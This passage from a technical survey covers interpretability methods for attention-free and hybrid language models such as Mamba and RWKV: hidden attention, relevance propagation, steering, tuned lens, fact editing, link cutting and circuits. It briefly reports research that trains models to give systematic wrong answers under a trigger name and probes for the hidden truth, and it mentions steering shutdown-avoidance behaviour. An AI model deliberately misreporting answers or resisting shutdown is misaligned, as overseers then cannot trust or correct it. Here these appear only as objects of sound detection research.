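Each new token multiplies everything already in the state by its own decay. Reading with the query $q_t$ turns each product $k_sv_s^\top$ into $(q_t^\top k_s)\,v_s$, so the output is

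$$y_t=\sum_{s\le t}w_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad w_{ts}=\Big(\prod_{u=s+1}^{t}a_u\Big)\,q_t^\top k_s .$$

This has the form of an attention head's output, with $w_{ts}$ in place of $\alpha_{ts}$. The weight is the match between query and key, multiplied by the fraction of the entry that remains after the tokens in between. For the current token, the product is empty, so the fraction is 1.

The table below shows this calculation for position 4 with decays $a_2=0.9$, $a_3=0.5$ and $a_4=0.9$. The last column gives the softmax attention weights for the same four matches, without the division by $\sqrt d$.

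| Token | Match with $q_4$ | Surviving share | Weight | Weight if $a_3=0.1$ | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.405 | 0.81 | 0.162 | 0.61 |
| 2 | -1 | 0.45 | -0.45 | -0.09 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |

Softmax gives a bad match a small positive weight, whereas the recurrent layer here gives token 2 a negative weight and so subtracts its value from the output. The recurrent weights add up to 1.81 rather than 1, so a weight of 0.45 does not mean 45% of the total, and a large weight on one token does not reduce the weights on the others.

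The fifth column shows a less obvious difference. Lowering $a_3$ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts token 1's weight from 0.81 to 0.162, although no query or key has changed. A small weight can therefore mean that the token's key did not match the query or that the layer had mostly forgotten the token. In Mamba-2, the layer computes $a_3$ from token 3, so token 3 caused the drop. But token 3's own weight stays at 0.45, and nothing in the row for position 4 shows that it was the cause.

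### Later keys also count under the delta rule

In Gated DeltaNet each new token multiplies the old state by a matrix, $M_u=a_u(I-b_uk_uk_u^\top)$, instead of a single number. Unrolling gives

$$w_{ts}=b_s\,q_t^\top M_tM_{t-1}\cdots M_{s+1}k_s .$$

Every token after $s$ now affects the weight through its key as well as its decay. The same formula covers Kimi Delta Attention if $M_u=(I-b_uk_uk_u^\top)\,\mathrm{Diag}(a_u)$. The order of the matrices matters because they generally don't commute.

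Suppose $a=b=1$, the first key is $k_1=(1,0)$ and the second is $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$. The second position reads with $q=(0,1)$, whose match with $k_1$ is zero. Under the plain sum, token 1 would have no weight. Under the delta rule its weight is

$$q^\top(I-k_2k_2^\top)k_1=0-0.8\times0.6=-0.48 .$$

When the layer wrote token 2, it first used $k_2$ to read $0.6v_1$ from the state, then stored the difference $v_2-0.6v_1$. A query that matches $k_2$ by 0.8 therefore gets back $0.8v_2-0.48v_1$. The query doesn't match token 1's key, so the weight of $-0.48$ on token 1 comes entirely from that correction. In the repainted door example, by contrast, the query matches the key of "red" perfectly, but the weight on "red" is zero because the layer has since written "blue" under the same key.

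### From thousands of maps to one picture

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) introduced hidden attention for the original Mamba, whose recurrent layer is called S6. In S6, each channel (one entry of the layer's input vector) has its own state of $N$ numbers, each decaying at its own rate. Unrolling the recurrence gives one table per number, and the channel's map is the sum of these $N$ tables.

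A layer with $D$ channels has $D$ maps, each made of $N$ tables, while an attention layer with $H$ heads has $H$ maps. The smallest Vision Mamba, an image model, has 384 channels, and the transformer of the same size has 3 heads. Since $D$ is typically about a hundred times $H$, Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer produces about $100N$ times as many tables as an attention layer. The maps within a layer follow a common pattern, because the channels share most of what forms their queries and keys and differ mainly in how quickly the influence of earlier inputs fades.

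There are too many maps to inspect individually, so Ali and colleagues averaged them over the channels of each layer. For display, they took absolute values and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. In such a picture, tokens 2 and 3 of the worked example would look the same, although the layer subtracts one and adds the other. Averaging can also cancel out a token's weights if they are positive in one channel and negative in another. Ali and colleagues point out that some conspicuous columns in their pictures have little activity before rescaling.

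The finding that Mamba attends mostly to nearby tokens needs similar care. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) plots hidden attention for a one-billion-parameter Mamba model on 256-token passages from books. The maps are bright along the diagonal and dark elsewhere, which suggests very short reach, but each row is divided by its largest value. If the current token had a weight of 1 and each of the 255 others a weight of 0.005, the others would be almost invisible, yet their weights would add up to about 1.3. Their combined effect would depend on whether their values point in similar directions.

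These averages already have an applied use. In *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*, Shirali and Narasimhan (2025) built a Vision Mamba model that predicts whether two proteins fit together, and averaged its hidden attention over all heads and layers to show which parts of the protein surface the model relied on.

### Tests on images and text

Ali and colleagues tested the maps mainly on image classifiers. They turned the maps into relevance scores in three ways: averaging over layers, rollout, and attribution, which combines the maps with gradients for the predicted class. They then blacked out parts of each picture in order of relevance and measured how accuracy changed. If the scores reflect what the model uses, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant parts are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first.

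By these measures, hidden attention was about as useful in Vision Mamba as real attention in a vision transformer. Ali and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank the two models. Vision Mamba's accuracy fell faster in five of the six comparisons, including all three where the least relevant parts were removed first. This may only mean that it is more sensitive to blacked-out patches. On film reviews, where they replaced words with a blank token, the attribution scores for a small Mamba did about as well as the equivalent scores for BERT, a transformer.

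The original maps leave out a good deal of the layer. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with its neighbours and an activation function called SiLU reshapes the result. Afterwards a gate computed from the current token scales each channel of the output. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, wrote all of these steps as tables and multiplied them:

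$$H=G\,W\,Z\,F .$$

$F$ holds the weights of the convolution, $W$ is the hidden attention derived above, and $Z$ and $G$ are diagonal matrices for the activation and the gate. SiLU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $x$, so $Z$ contains those factors, treated as constants.

The convolution alone can change how tokens rank by weight. Suppose it takes 0.7 of the current token and 0.3 of the one before. The weights 0.81, -0.45, 0.45 and 1 then become 0.43, -0.18, 0.62 and 0.70, so token 3 now has a larger weight than token 1. The gate multiplies a whole row by one number, so it cannot change the ranking within a channel. But the gate matters when averaging over channels, because a channel whose gate is nearly shut should count for very little.

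The table gives the scores on the standard ImageNet images, measured as the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. The first two columns of numbers are for the same Mamba model.

| Test | Relevance score | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, whole layer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first (lower is better) | averaged maps | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| | rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
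| | attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Least relevant first (higher is better) | averaged maps | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| | rollout | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| | attribution | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

Including the whole layer helped in every row. Wolf and colleagues also tested how well the maps separate the object in a picture from its background. The full version classified 79.6 percent of pixels correctly. Leaving out the convolution lowered this to 70.0 percent and leaving out the gate lowered it to 75.1 percent, while leaving out the activation made almost no difference. Maps of the recurrence alone reached 72.4 percent, slightly better than the 70.0 percent for maps that included the gate and the activation but not the convolution.

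The gains on language were smaller. On school science questions, the new maps improved one word-replacement score by about 2 percent and another by a little over 10 percent. Wolf and colleagues also used the maps in a technique that adds explanations to the examples in a prompt. On a test of recognising sarcasm, a Mamba model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 44.5 percent without explanations, 53.1 percent with explanations from the older maps and 56.2 percent with explanations from the newer ones. Across all the tasks they tried, the newer maps scored an average of 1.2 points higher than the older ones, a much smaller difference than adding explanations of either kind made.

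The same algebra gives tables of weights for other recurrent layers, but their contents differ. RecurrentGemma has no queries or keys, and a token's weight depends only on how strongly the layer wrote it and how much it has faded since. The early version of RWKV that Wolf and colleagues analysed divides by the sum of its weights, so before the gate they are positive and add up to 1, as in softmax attention. But they depend on the earlier token's key and its distance, and the current token has no query to select among them. In RWKV-7, the rule is different, and later tokens erase earlier ones.

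### Contributions as vectors

Treating the activation as a fixed factor gives an exact total, but it hides an ambiguity in how that total is divided among tokens. The convolution blends several tokens before SiLU is applied, and SiLU is not additive. For example, SiLU(2) is 1.76, while SiLU(1) plus SiLU(1) is 1.46. If two tokens each contributed 1 to the blend, there is no unique way to divide the 1.76 between them.

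Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, apply SiLU to each token's part separately and accept that the parts no longer add up exactly. They then carry each part through the recurrence, the gate and the layer's final projection to get a vector for the contribution of token $j$ to the layer's output at position $i$. The length of this vector is a single score for the pair, so there is no need to average over channels. A variant measures how much subtracting the vector would shrink the output, so a contribution that opposes the rest of the output scores low.

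Pitorro and Treviso's most informative test used models with 13 million parameters, trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens. They knew in advance which pairs of tokens the maps should link, since each copied token must come from its original. They scored the maps by average precision, which is 1 when a method ranks all the correct pairs first, and allowed for a shift of one position in either direction, which is sensible given the convolution. For Mamba-2, LaTIM reached 0.86 and the original hidden attention 0.49. For Mamba-1 the gap was narrower, with 0.47 for the best LaTIM variant and 0.36 for hidden attention.

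They also compared the maps with word alignments for German sentences that a small Mamba-1 had translated into English. The alignment error was 0.46 for LaTIM and 0.84 for hidden attention, each in its best layer. This test is less conclusive because the model may take the content of a German word from a later position that already contains it, so a map could describe the model correctly and still disagree with the alignment.

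Pitorro and Treviso used LaTIM to examine a mistake made by a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters. They gave the model a text containing several names, each with a number, and asked for the number that belonged to "itchy-obligation". The model gave a wrong number, and the LaTIM map showed that it had not singled out the right name. The older hidden attention maps often highlighted misleading tokens in such cases.

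The approximation error grew with depth, from an average of 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last. To remove it, Pitorro and Treviso trained a version of the model without the activation. The parts then add up exactly, and translation quality hardly changed (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard score). Developers who plan for it may therefore get an exact map with little loss of quality, but this doesn't help with existing models. Pitorro and Treviso say the method could extend to DeltaNet and hybrids might need adapted versions, but they tested only Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. None of the tests described so far covered the delta-rule layers of Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3.

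### Passing relevance backwards

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) start from the model's score for its answer and pass it back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs at each step. The total must stay the same from layer to layer. They don't use attention weights because they argue that a method built on them inherits the weaknesses of attention as an explanation, including a possible misalignment between the tokens and the attention scores.

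A simple way to do this is to multiply each input by its gradient, but in Mamba the results don't add up to the output. One reason is that the gate multiplies two branches that both depend on the input. If the recurrent branch produces $2x$ and the gate $3x$, their product at $x=1$ is 6, but multiplying $x$ by the gradient of $6x^2$ gives 12. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, which brings the total back to 6. For the activation, it holds SiLU's scaling factor constant, as in the table $Z$ above. In the recurrence, it holds the decays, keys and queries constant, so that relevance reaches earlier tokens only through their values.

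Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the result by removing words in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measuring the difference in the model's score. A random order gives a difference of about zero. For a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba on film reviews, the difference was 1.25 with MambaLRP and 0.63 with the better of two methods based on hidden attention. On images, the differences were 4.72 and 2.68. The comparison used the original hidden-attention maps, which cover only the recurrence, and did not include the whole-layer maps of Wolf and colleagues.

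However, MambaLRP did badly on Pitorro and Treviso's copying test. Its average precision for Mamba-1 was 0.22, below hidden attention, and on a second measure it scored 0.40, where random guessing gives 0.5. It did well on the translation test, where its single map for the whole model had an error of 0.50, compared with 0.68 for LaTIM's whole-model variant. Each team's method came out ahead on most of its own tests. The teams were also measuring different things, since removing a word can change the answer a great deal even if a given layer didn't copy from that word.

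MambaLRP can be used to check whether a model based a correct answer on the right evidence. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences and asked a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model for it. The tokens that MambaLRP scored as most relevant were at the passkey's position. In an image classifier, the method showed that a Chinese watermark had influenced the prediction.

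The watermark also shows why agreement with people is a poor test of such a map. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP maps from Vision Mamba with records of where people looked in the same pictures. For natural images, the maps covered nearly the same regions as human gaze, but the strength of relevance within those regions had almost no linear correlation with gaze. The map could be wrong, or it could equally be right and the model uses different features than people do.

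### Is an exact rewriting an explanation?

For the recurrence itself, hidden attention is exact: the weighted sum equals the layer's output, apart from rounding error. The argument for treating it as an explanation is that a transformer's attention map is exact in the same sense, and researchers find those maps useful.

The main problem with the argument is that the weights also depend on the tokens. Ali and colleagues describe a task, count in row, that shows this. The input is a string of ones and zeros, and the output at each position is the length of the current run of ones. A recurrent state of one number can solve it if the decay equals the input, so that $h_t=x_th_{t-1}+x_t$. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the last output is 1. For that output, the first two tokens have a weight of 0. The third has a weight of 1 but contributes nothing because its value is 0.

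Changing that zero to a one raises the output to 4. Only 1 of the additional 3 comes from the changed token's own value. The other 2 come from the first two tokens, whose weights rise from 0 to 1. Before the change, the exact decomposition assigned the third token a contribution of zero, although that token had determined the result by erasing the memory.

Softmax attention has this problem too. Each weight depends on other tokens, because a token with a strongly matching key takes weight away from all the rest. But in a softmax map that token is easy to find because it has a large weight of its own, whereas the token that causes the forgetting in a recurrent layer may have a weight of any size.

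MambaLRP has the same difficulty, because holding the decays constant discards the effect a token has by making other tokens fade. Yet this step helped the most in the paper's tests. Letting relevance flow through the decays, keys and queries lowered the score on film reviews from 1.98 to 0.58. One possible reason is that a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it is a poor guide to how a decay changes when a whole word is removed. Replacing tokens and running the model again is a safer way to find those that make others fade.

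Exactness also does not determine a unique map. Wolf and colleagues note that a table of weights can always approximate a mixing layer, and they reserve the word "attention" for cases where the table depends on the input. Even input-dependent tables can divide credit differently. If the recurrent branch outputs 2 and the gate 3, their formulation assigns the whole product of 6 to the tokens that supplied the recurrent branch. MambaLRP assigns 3 to those tokens and 3 to the current token, which set the gate. Both divisions add up to 6, so the case for either has to rest on experiments rather than algebra.

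Another defence is that some recurrent networks learn to attend. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that gated linear recurrent networks trained on small regression problems came to use an attention-based algorithm to learn from the examples in their input. For such a network, the attention view is more than a convenient notation because it describes what training produced. But the problems were artificial, and the result does not show that the average of a thousand channel maps in a large language model corresponds to any such algorithm.

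A hidden attention map is best read as showing how much of each value reached each position within one layer, given the decays, keys and gates that the model computed on a particular text. That is enough to choose which links between tokens to cut in an experiment, but it doesn't establish what would happen on a different text.

### Joining the two kinds of map in a hybrid

In principle, hidden attention supplies the tables that rollout needs for a hybrid's recurrent layers. One would multiply these tables and the attention layers' maps in layer order, as in the four-token example of the previous section. No published study appears to have done this for a trained hybrid and checked the result, although the literature is growing quickly and one may exist.

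In the closest study, *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA hybrid by discarding the parts of a video that had little to do with the question. They scored the video tokens using the actual attention map in each attention layer and a score derived from hidden attention in each Mamba layer. They used the scores one layer at a time and did not multiply them across layers.

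In their tests, the exact weight was a poor guide to which tokens to keep. Keeping about a quarter of the tokens according to this weight, which includes decay, lowered average accuracy by up to 8.1 points. When they left out the decay and used only the match between query and key, average accuracy on three video tests was 61.98 percent, against 61.97 with every token kept. In some layers, the exact weight was close to zero for early parts of the video, however relevant their content. The exact weight can still be right as a description of the layer. An early token may have contributed almost nothing through that layer and still be worth keeping, because an attention layer further up can read it directly.

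Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the tokens they kept had absorbed from those they dropped. They ran each model once on the whole video and once with only the most important tokens, then compared the vectors at those tokens. With 256 frames cut to the equivalent of 32, the angle between the vectors at about two fifths of the model's depth was 45.2 degrees in the hybrid and 22.2 degrees in a transformer. The models also differ in size and training history, so recurrence may not account for the whole gap. Still, the hybrid's vectors depended heavily on tokens at other positions, which is when an attention map alone is most likely to mislead.

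Multiplying averaged maps would probably not be good enough. An attention head reads only some directions of the vector at each position, and a recurrent layer may write information from an earlier token in directions the head ignores. The averaged map would still count that token. Contribution vectors like those of LaTIM could avoid this error, since one can multiply them by the head's value matrix before measuring their length. One would still need a way to carry them through the feed-forward layers in between, which are not additive either.

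## Which transformer methods work on models with no attention at all?

Many interpretability methods built for transformers read or change the residual stream, which attention-free models also have, without using an attention map. These methods should carry over with almost no changes, and only those that inspect or mask particular attention weights should need a substitute. Experiments on Mamba and RWKV largely support this. The main surprise was the short convolution, which moves information forward by a token or two before the recurrence starts, so researchers have to look for that information in a different place.

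Most of these experiments date from 2024 and used the original Mamba or versions 4 and 5 of RWKV, with at most 7 billion parameters. Developers have since turned to Mamba-2 and delta-rule layers, mostly inside hybrids. Some later studies still used purely recurrent models. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) took a method for cutting links between tokens and extended it to Mamba-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) returned to the smallest Mamba. None of the earlier or later studies tested a delta-rule layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists transfer beyond transformers as an open problem.

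### Steering, early predictions and hidden answers

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three residual-stream methods with hardly any changes. For steering, they trained Mamba-2.8B and RWKV-v5 7B on chat data and compared them with two transformers of similar size, BTLM-3B and Llama-2-7B.

Paulo and colleagues made the steering vectors from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the answer letter at the end. In each pair, one letter marked the answer that showed a behaviour, such as making up facts or trying to avoid being shut down, and the other marked the answer that showed the opposite. The steering vector for a layer is the average activation at the letters for the behaviour minus the average at the letters for its opposite. They then multiplied this vector by a number, usually between -3 and 3, and added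 it to the residual stream.

Steering worked best in the middle layers. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and had little or no effect on some behaviours in either model, including flattery and refusing requests. RWKV responded less than Llama for some behaviours, but its responses were more consistent from layer to layer. These figures are somewhat high because Paulo and colleagues report the layer with the largest effect for each multiplier.

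One can also steer a recurrent model's state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of averages for the state and added it there, which also changed both models' answers. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. They suspect that the interventions overlap. A vector added to the residual stream enters the keys and values that later layers write into their states, so steering the residual stream already changes those states.

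State steering can be simpler to apply when the model writes longer texts. Ordinary steering adds the vector at every new token, whereas Paulo and colleagues changed RWKV's state only once, just before the reply. With a vector made from an instruction to use French minus an instruction to write in English, the model told a story about a dog in French. They give a handful of such stories but no success rate. The effect would probably wear off in long replies, since the state decays.

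The second method reads off what the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each word in the vocabulary. The tuned lens computes

$$\mathrm{scores}_\ell=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell),$$

where researchers train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the result resembles the model's final prediction. The older logit lens leaves out this correction and applies $W_U$ directly. Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4 3B. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

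In Mamba's first layers, both lenses returned the current token instead of the next one. This happens because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, so a vector that has barely changed since the input still matches its own token best. Recurrence isn't the cause, so a transformer that shares the matrix this way should behave similarly.

The third experiment tested whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B on true-or-false tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained the probes only on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. They measured the chance that a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

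The best probe compared an activation with the averages for true and false statements. It scored 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM, a transformer. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, scored 0.76 and 0.69. These scores are averages across tasks. Mamba's ranged from 0.98 on a sentiment task to about 0.5 on two arithmetic tasks, where BTLM's probes did no better. Mamba did slightly worse than BTLM on a related test, which used only the probe outputs to detect questions of the Bob type. It scored 0.76 to 0.82, against 0.81 to 0.85 for BTLM.

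### Finding and editing a fact

Earlier researchers traced factual recall in transformers largely to the feed-forward layers. Mamba has no feed-forward layers, so it was unclear which parts of the model recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size.

They began with transplants. The model reads a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan played, and then the same prompt with Pelé in his place. While it processes the Pelé prompt, one replaces a single activation with the one recorded for Jordan and checks how far the probability of "basketball" recovers:

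$$\text{effect}=\frac{p_{\text{transplant}}-p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}}-p_{\text{Pelé}}}.$$

If "basketball" has a probability of 0.8 after the Jordan prompt, 0.1 after the Pelé prompt and 0.45 after the transplant, the effect is 0.5.

Averaged over 400 facts, the transplant had a large effect in two places: the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the late layers. The late effect is unsurprising, since a transplant there restores most of what the model had already computed. The effect at the subject's name matches previous findings in transformers and suggests that Mamba also collects facts about a person at the end of the name.

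Within layers, Mamba resembled transformers less closely. The output of the recurrence mattered only at the end of the prompt, much like the output of attention in a transformer. But a transformer's feed-forward layers matter strongly only at the subject, and no part of a Mamba layer did. The layer's output matrix was important both at the subject and at the end of the prompt.

Sharma and colleagues then edited facts with ROME, a method that treats a weight matrix $W$ as a table of associations. Let $k_*$ be the input that the matrix receives at the last token of "Emmanuel Macron", and let $v_*$ be an output that would make the model name England instead of France as the country he is president of. A gradient search finds $v_*$. The edited matrix is

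$$W'=W+(v_*-Wk_*)\,u^\top,\qquad u^\top k_*=1,$$

so $W'k_*=v_*$. Any other input $x$ gets an output that differs from the old one by $(v_*-Wk_*)(u^\top x)$. The edit therefore leaves other facts alone as long as $u^\top x$ is close to zero for them.

This calculation needs only a matrix to edit, so it doesn't depend on attention or feed-forward layers. Sharma and colleagues used 2,000 facts to test edits to three matrices in every layer: the one that feeds the convolution and the recurrence, the one that feeds the gate, and the output matrix. Editing any of the three worked well in a range of early and middle layers. The output matrix gave the best results overall, counting rewordings of the edited fact and damage to related facts. An edit counted as effective if the new answer became more probable than the old one, even if a third answer was more probable than both.

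The transplants would have been a poor way to choose which matrix to edit. Someone relying on them would have picked the gate, whose effect was weak but concentrated at the subject, and edits to the gate failed abruptly in some middle layers. Earlier work on transformers had found the same mismatch between where a fact appears to be stored and where an edit works best.

Sharma and colleagues also tried replacing everything between the subject's vector and the answer with a single linear map, which they estimated from five examples. The map gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and for 11 in Pythia, a transformer. It failed in both models when a question had many possible answers.

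One proposed explanation for the resemblance between Mamba and transformers is that both process text from left to right. A model can't tell who the subject is until the end of the name, so it makes sense to look up facts there, whatever mechanism moves information between tokens. If this explanation is right, the same pattern should appear in delta-rule models. The evidence so far comes from comparing one Mamba model with transformers.

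### Cutting a link without an attention weight

One of the methods requires attention weights. To test whether information passes from an earlier token $s$ to a later position $t$, researchers set the attention weight between them to zero in a few layers and check whether the model's answer gets worse. Mamba does not compute such weights, and Sharma and colleagues found it hard to remove one token's contribution to a later position because the convolution and activation function first mix that token with its neighbours.

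They used a less precise intervention instead. In ten neighbouring layers at a time, they replaced what a token feeds into the convolution and recurrence with an average over 10,000 tokens of encyclopaedia text, so those layers could not carry anything specific about that token to later positions. Blocking the words outside the subject in the early-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to half. Blocking the subject lowered it in the earliest layers and again around layers 43 to 48. Because the intervention also keeps the token's information from every position in between, it can't show that information passes directly from the subject to the last position.

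Endy and colleagues cut single links by using the hidden-attention weights $w_{ts}$ from the previous section. They set one weight to zero, so the output becomes

$$y_t'=y_t-w_{ts}v_s .$$

The cut leaves the state unchanged, so the next position can still read token $s$ from it. If token 1 has a weight of 0.81 at position 4, the cut removes $0.81\,v_1$ from position 4 and changes nothing else in that layer.

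Sharma and colleagues' objection still applies to this finer cut, because the cut leaves the convolution unchanged. In the previous section's example, a convolution that takes 0.7 of each token and 0.3 of the one before lowered token 1's total weight from 0.81 to 0.43. Setting token 1's hidden-attention weight to zero removes only the term $0.7\times0.81=0.567$. The other term, $0.3\times(-0.45)=-0.135$, remains because token 1 still reaches position 4 through token 2.

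Endy and colleagues tested 672 facts that all their models answered correctly, cutting links to the last token in nine consecutive layers at a time. In the original Mamba, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2, cutting the links from the subject in layers somewhat past the middle made the right answer much less likely. This agrees with the damage that Sharma and colleagues saw around layers 43 to 48. The finer cut gives more confidence that information about the subject reaches the last position through the recurrence, without relays at the positions in between.

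Other results differed between the architectures. GPT-2 relied on the words that state the relation, such as "is owned by", in its first layers, while the Mamba models relied on them in later layers. Cutting the link to the first token of the text also hurt GPT-2's performance but not that of the Mamba models. That fits the usual account of attention sinks, since recurrent weights, unlike attention weights, don't have to add up to 1.

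Endy and colleagues then cut the subject's links in only some of a layer's channels. Cutting them in the slowest-decaying third of channels did about as much damage as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fastest-decaying third did almost none. This is expected, since a channel whose contents decay within a few words retains little of the subject by the end of the prompt. They ranked the channels by fixed weights, although the actual decay also depends on the text.

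In the original Mamba, cutting the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. Endy and colleagues do not explain why. The increase may not reflect better recall. They kept only facts that the models already answered correctly, so any change that made a model more certain of its first choice would look like an improvement.

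### Circuits and the convolution's one-token shift

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough to perform a particular task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for one in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. They used a standard task from transformer research. For example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to somebody, and the model has to name Lucas as the recipient. The model gave the correct name about 96 percent of the time.

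One experiment tested which layers need to move information between tokens. It corrupted each layer by replacing the convolution's input with the input from a prompt containing a different name. The recurrence comes after the convolution, so this one replacement corrupts both routes between positions. The experiment started with every layer corrupted, then restored the most helpful layer, then the next, until the model was right about 90 percent of the time. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set found this way, and layer 39 was always restored first.

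Within layer 39, information about a name entered the state one token after the name. Transplanting the parts of the convolution separately showed that the convolution had moved it there. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also change the name stored at that position, using the same arithmetic as a steering vector but inside a token mixer. They averaged the vectors entering the recurrence for each name, then subtracted the old name's average and added the new name's. The model ranked the new name above the old one more than 95 percent of the time.

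A name's average worked equally well in any of the first three positions, but not for the names in the second sentence. The layer's input therefore differs between a name's first and second appearances. This model's convolution reaches only two positions back, which is too short to tell the two sentences apart, so some earlier layer must have introduced the difference.

Automatic methods for finding circuits can also be run on Mamba. The main one estimates how much a connection between two layers matters by multiplying the change in the first layer's output by a gradient at the second. It works because the residual stream is a sum of layer outputs in Mamba, as in transformers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted it to score connections separately at each token. As an additional check, they removed every connection out of layer 39 except those at the last token, and accuracy fell only from 85.2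 to 83.8 percent. The search doesn't show what the connections it finds do, and what the layers before and after layer 39 do was still largely unknown.

The one-token shift also appears in another model and task. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) studied how a Mamba model with 130 million parameters continues a repeated pair. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the model tends to predict B. Transformers usually do this with two attention heads. One brings information about A to the position of B. The other finds that position when A appears again and copies B.

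When a text contained A followed by B, and later A again, Mamba relied mostly on layer 17 to predict B. Replacing that layer's state just before the second A with the state from a text with a different B lowered the score of B by 8 to 10 points, over distances of 8 to 128 tokens. Wang and colleagues then replaced the inputs to the recurrence one position at a time. Changing the input at A or at B had no effect, but changing it at the token after B lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, because the convolution had combined A and B at that position.

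The update rule helps explain why a convolution is so useful here. A layer writes the product of a key and a value, both computed from the same position. Without mixing tokens first, it could only store B under a key made from B, which doesn't help the model later retrieve what followed A. The convolution puts both tokens in one vector, so the key can reflect A and the value can reflect B. The recurrence then carries this association to the second A. An earlier layer could in principle do the mixing instead.

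This doesn't explain the delay. The convolution already covers both A and B at B's position, so the layer could write the pair one token sooner. Both Wang and colleagues and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know why it doesn't.

The shift also makes the link-cutting results harder to interpret. In "Beats Music is owned by", some layers may store information about "Music" at the position of "is", which Endy and colleagues counted as a relation word. Some of Mamba's apparent reliance on relation words in later layers could then be reliance on the subject. Cutting the links from the word right after the subject separately from the rest could test this.

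### Comparing features across architectures

Individual entries of an activation rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few learned features, many of which have a clear meaning, such as one that is active on website addresses. Wang and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder, with 24,576 features, on the residual stream after each layer of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M. They ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated with it most closely.

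The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. For comparison, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with a second Pythia of the same design, trained from a different random seed, and got 0.76. Two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia gave 0.81. By this measure, changing the architecture reduced the similarity between features only slightly more than retraining the same architecture did. Matching features also tended to be at similar relative depths. Results for a small RWKV model were similar, though slightly lower.

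The comparison was slightly uneven because Mamba-130M has 24 layers and Pythia-160M has 12. Each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidates in Mamba but only 295,000 in the second Pythia, and a larger pool produces better matches by chance. However, searching from Mamba into Pythia's smaller pool gave even higher correlations, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Mamba's larger share of simple features. The closest matches were mostly features for single tokens or punctuation marks, which any model of English text is likely to learn. Complex features matched less well, but this was also true between the two Pythias.

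Nagaraj and colleagues report that 99.98 percent of Mamba-130M's features are aligned with a feature in Pythia-70M. They compared one middle layer from each model on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each pair of features, they divided the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was, and counted the pair as aligned if the result was above 0.35.

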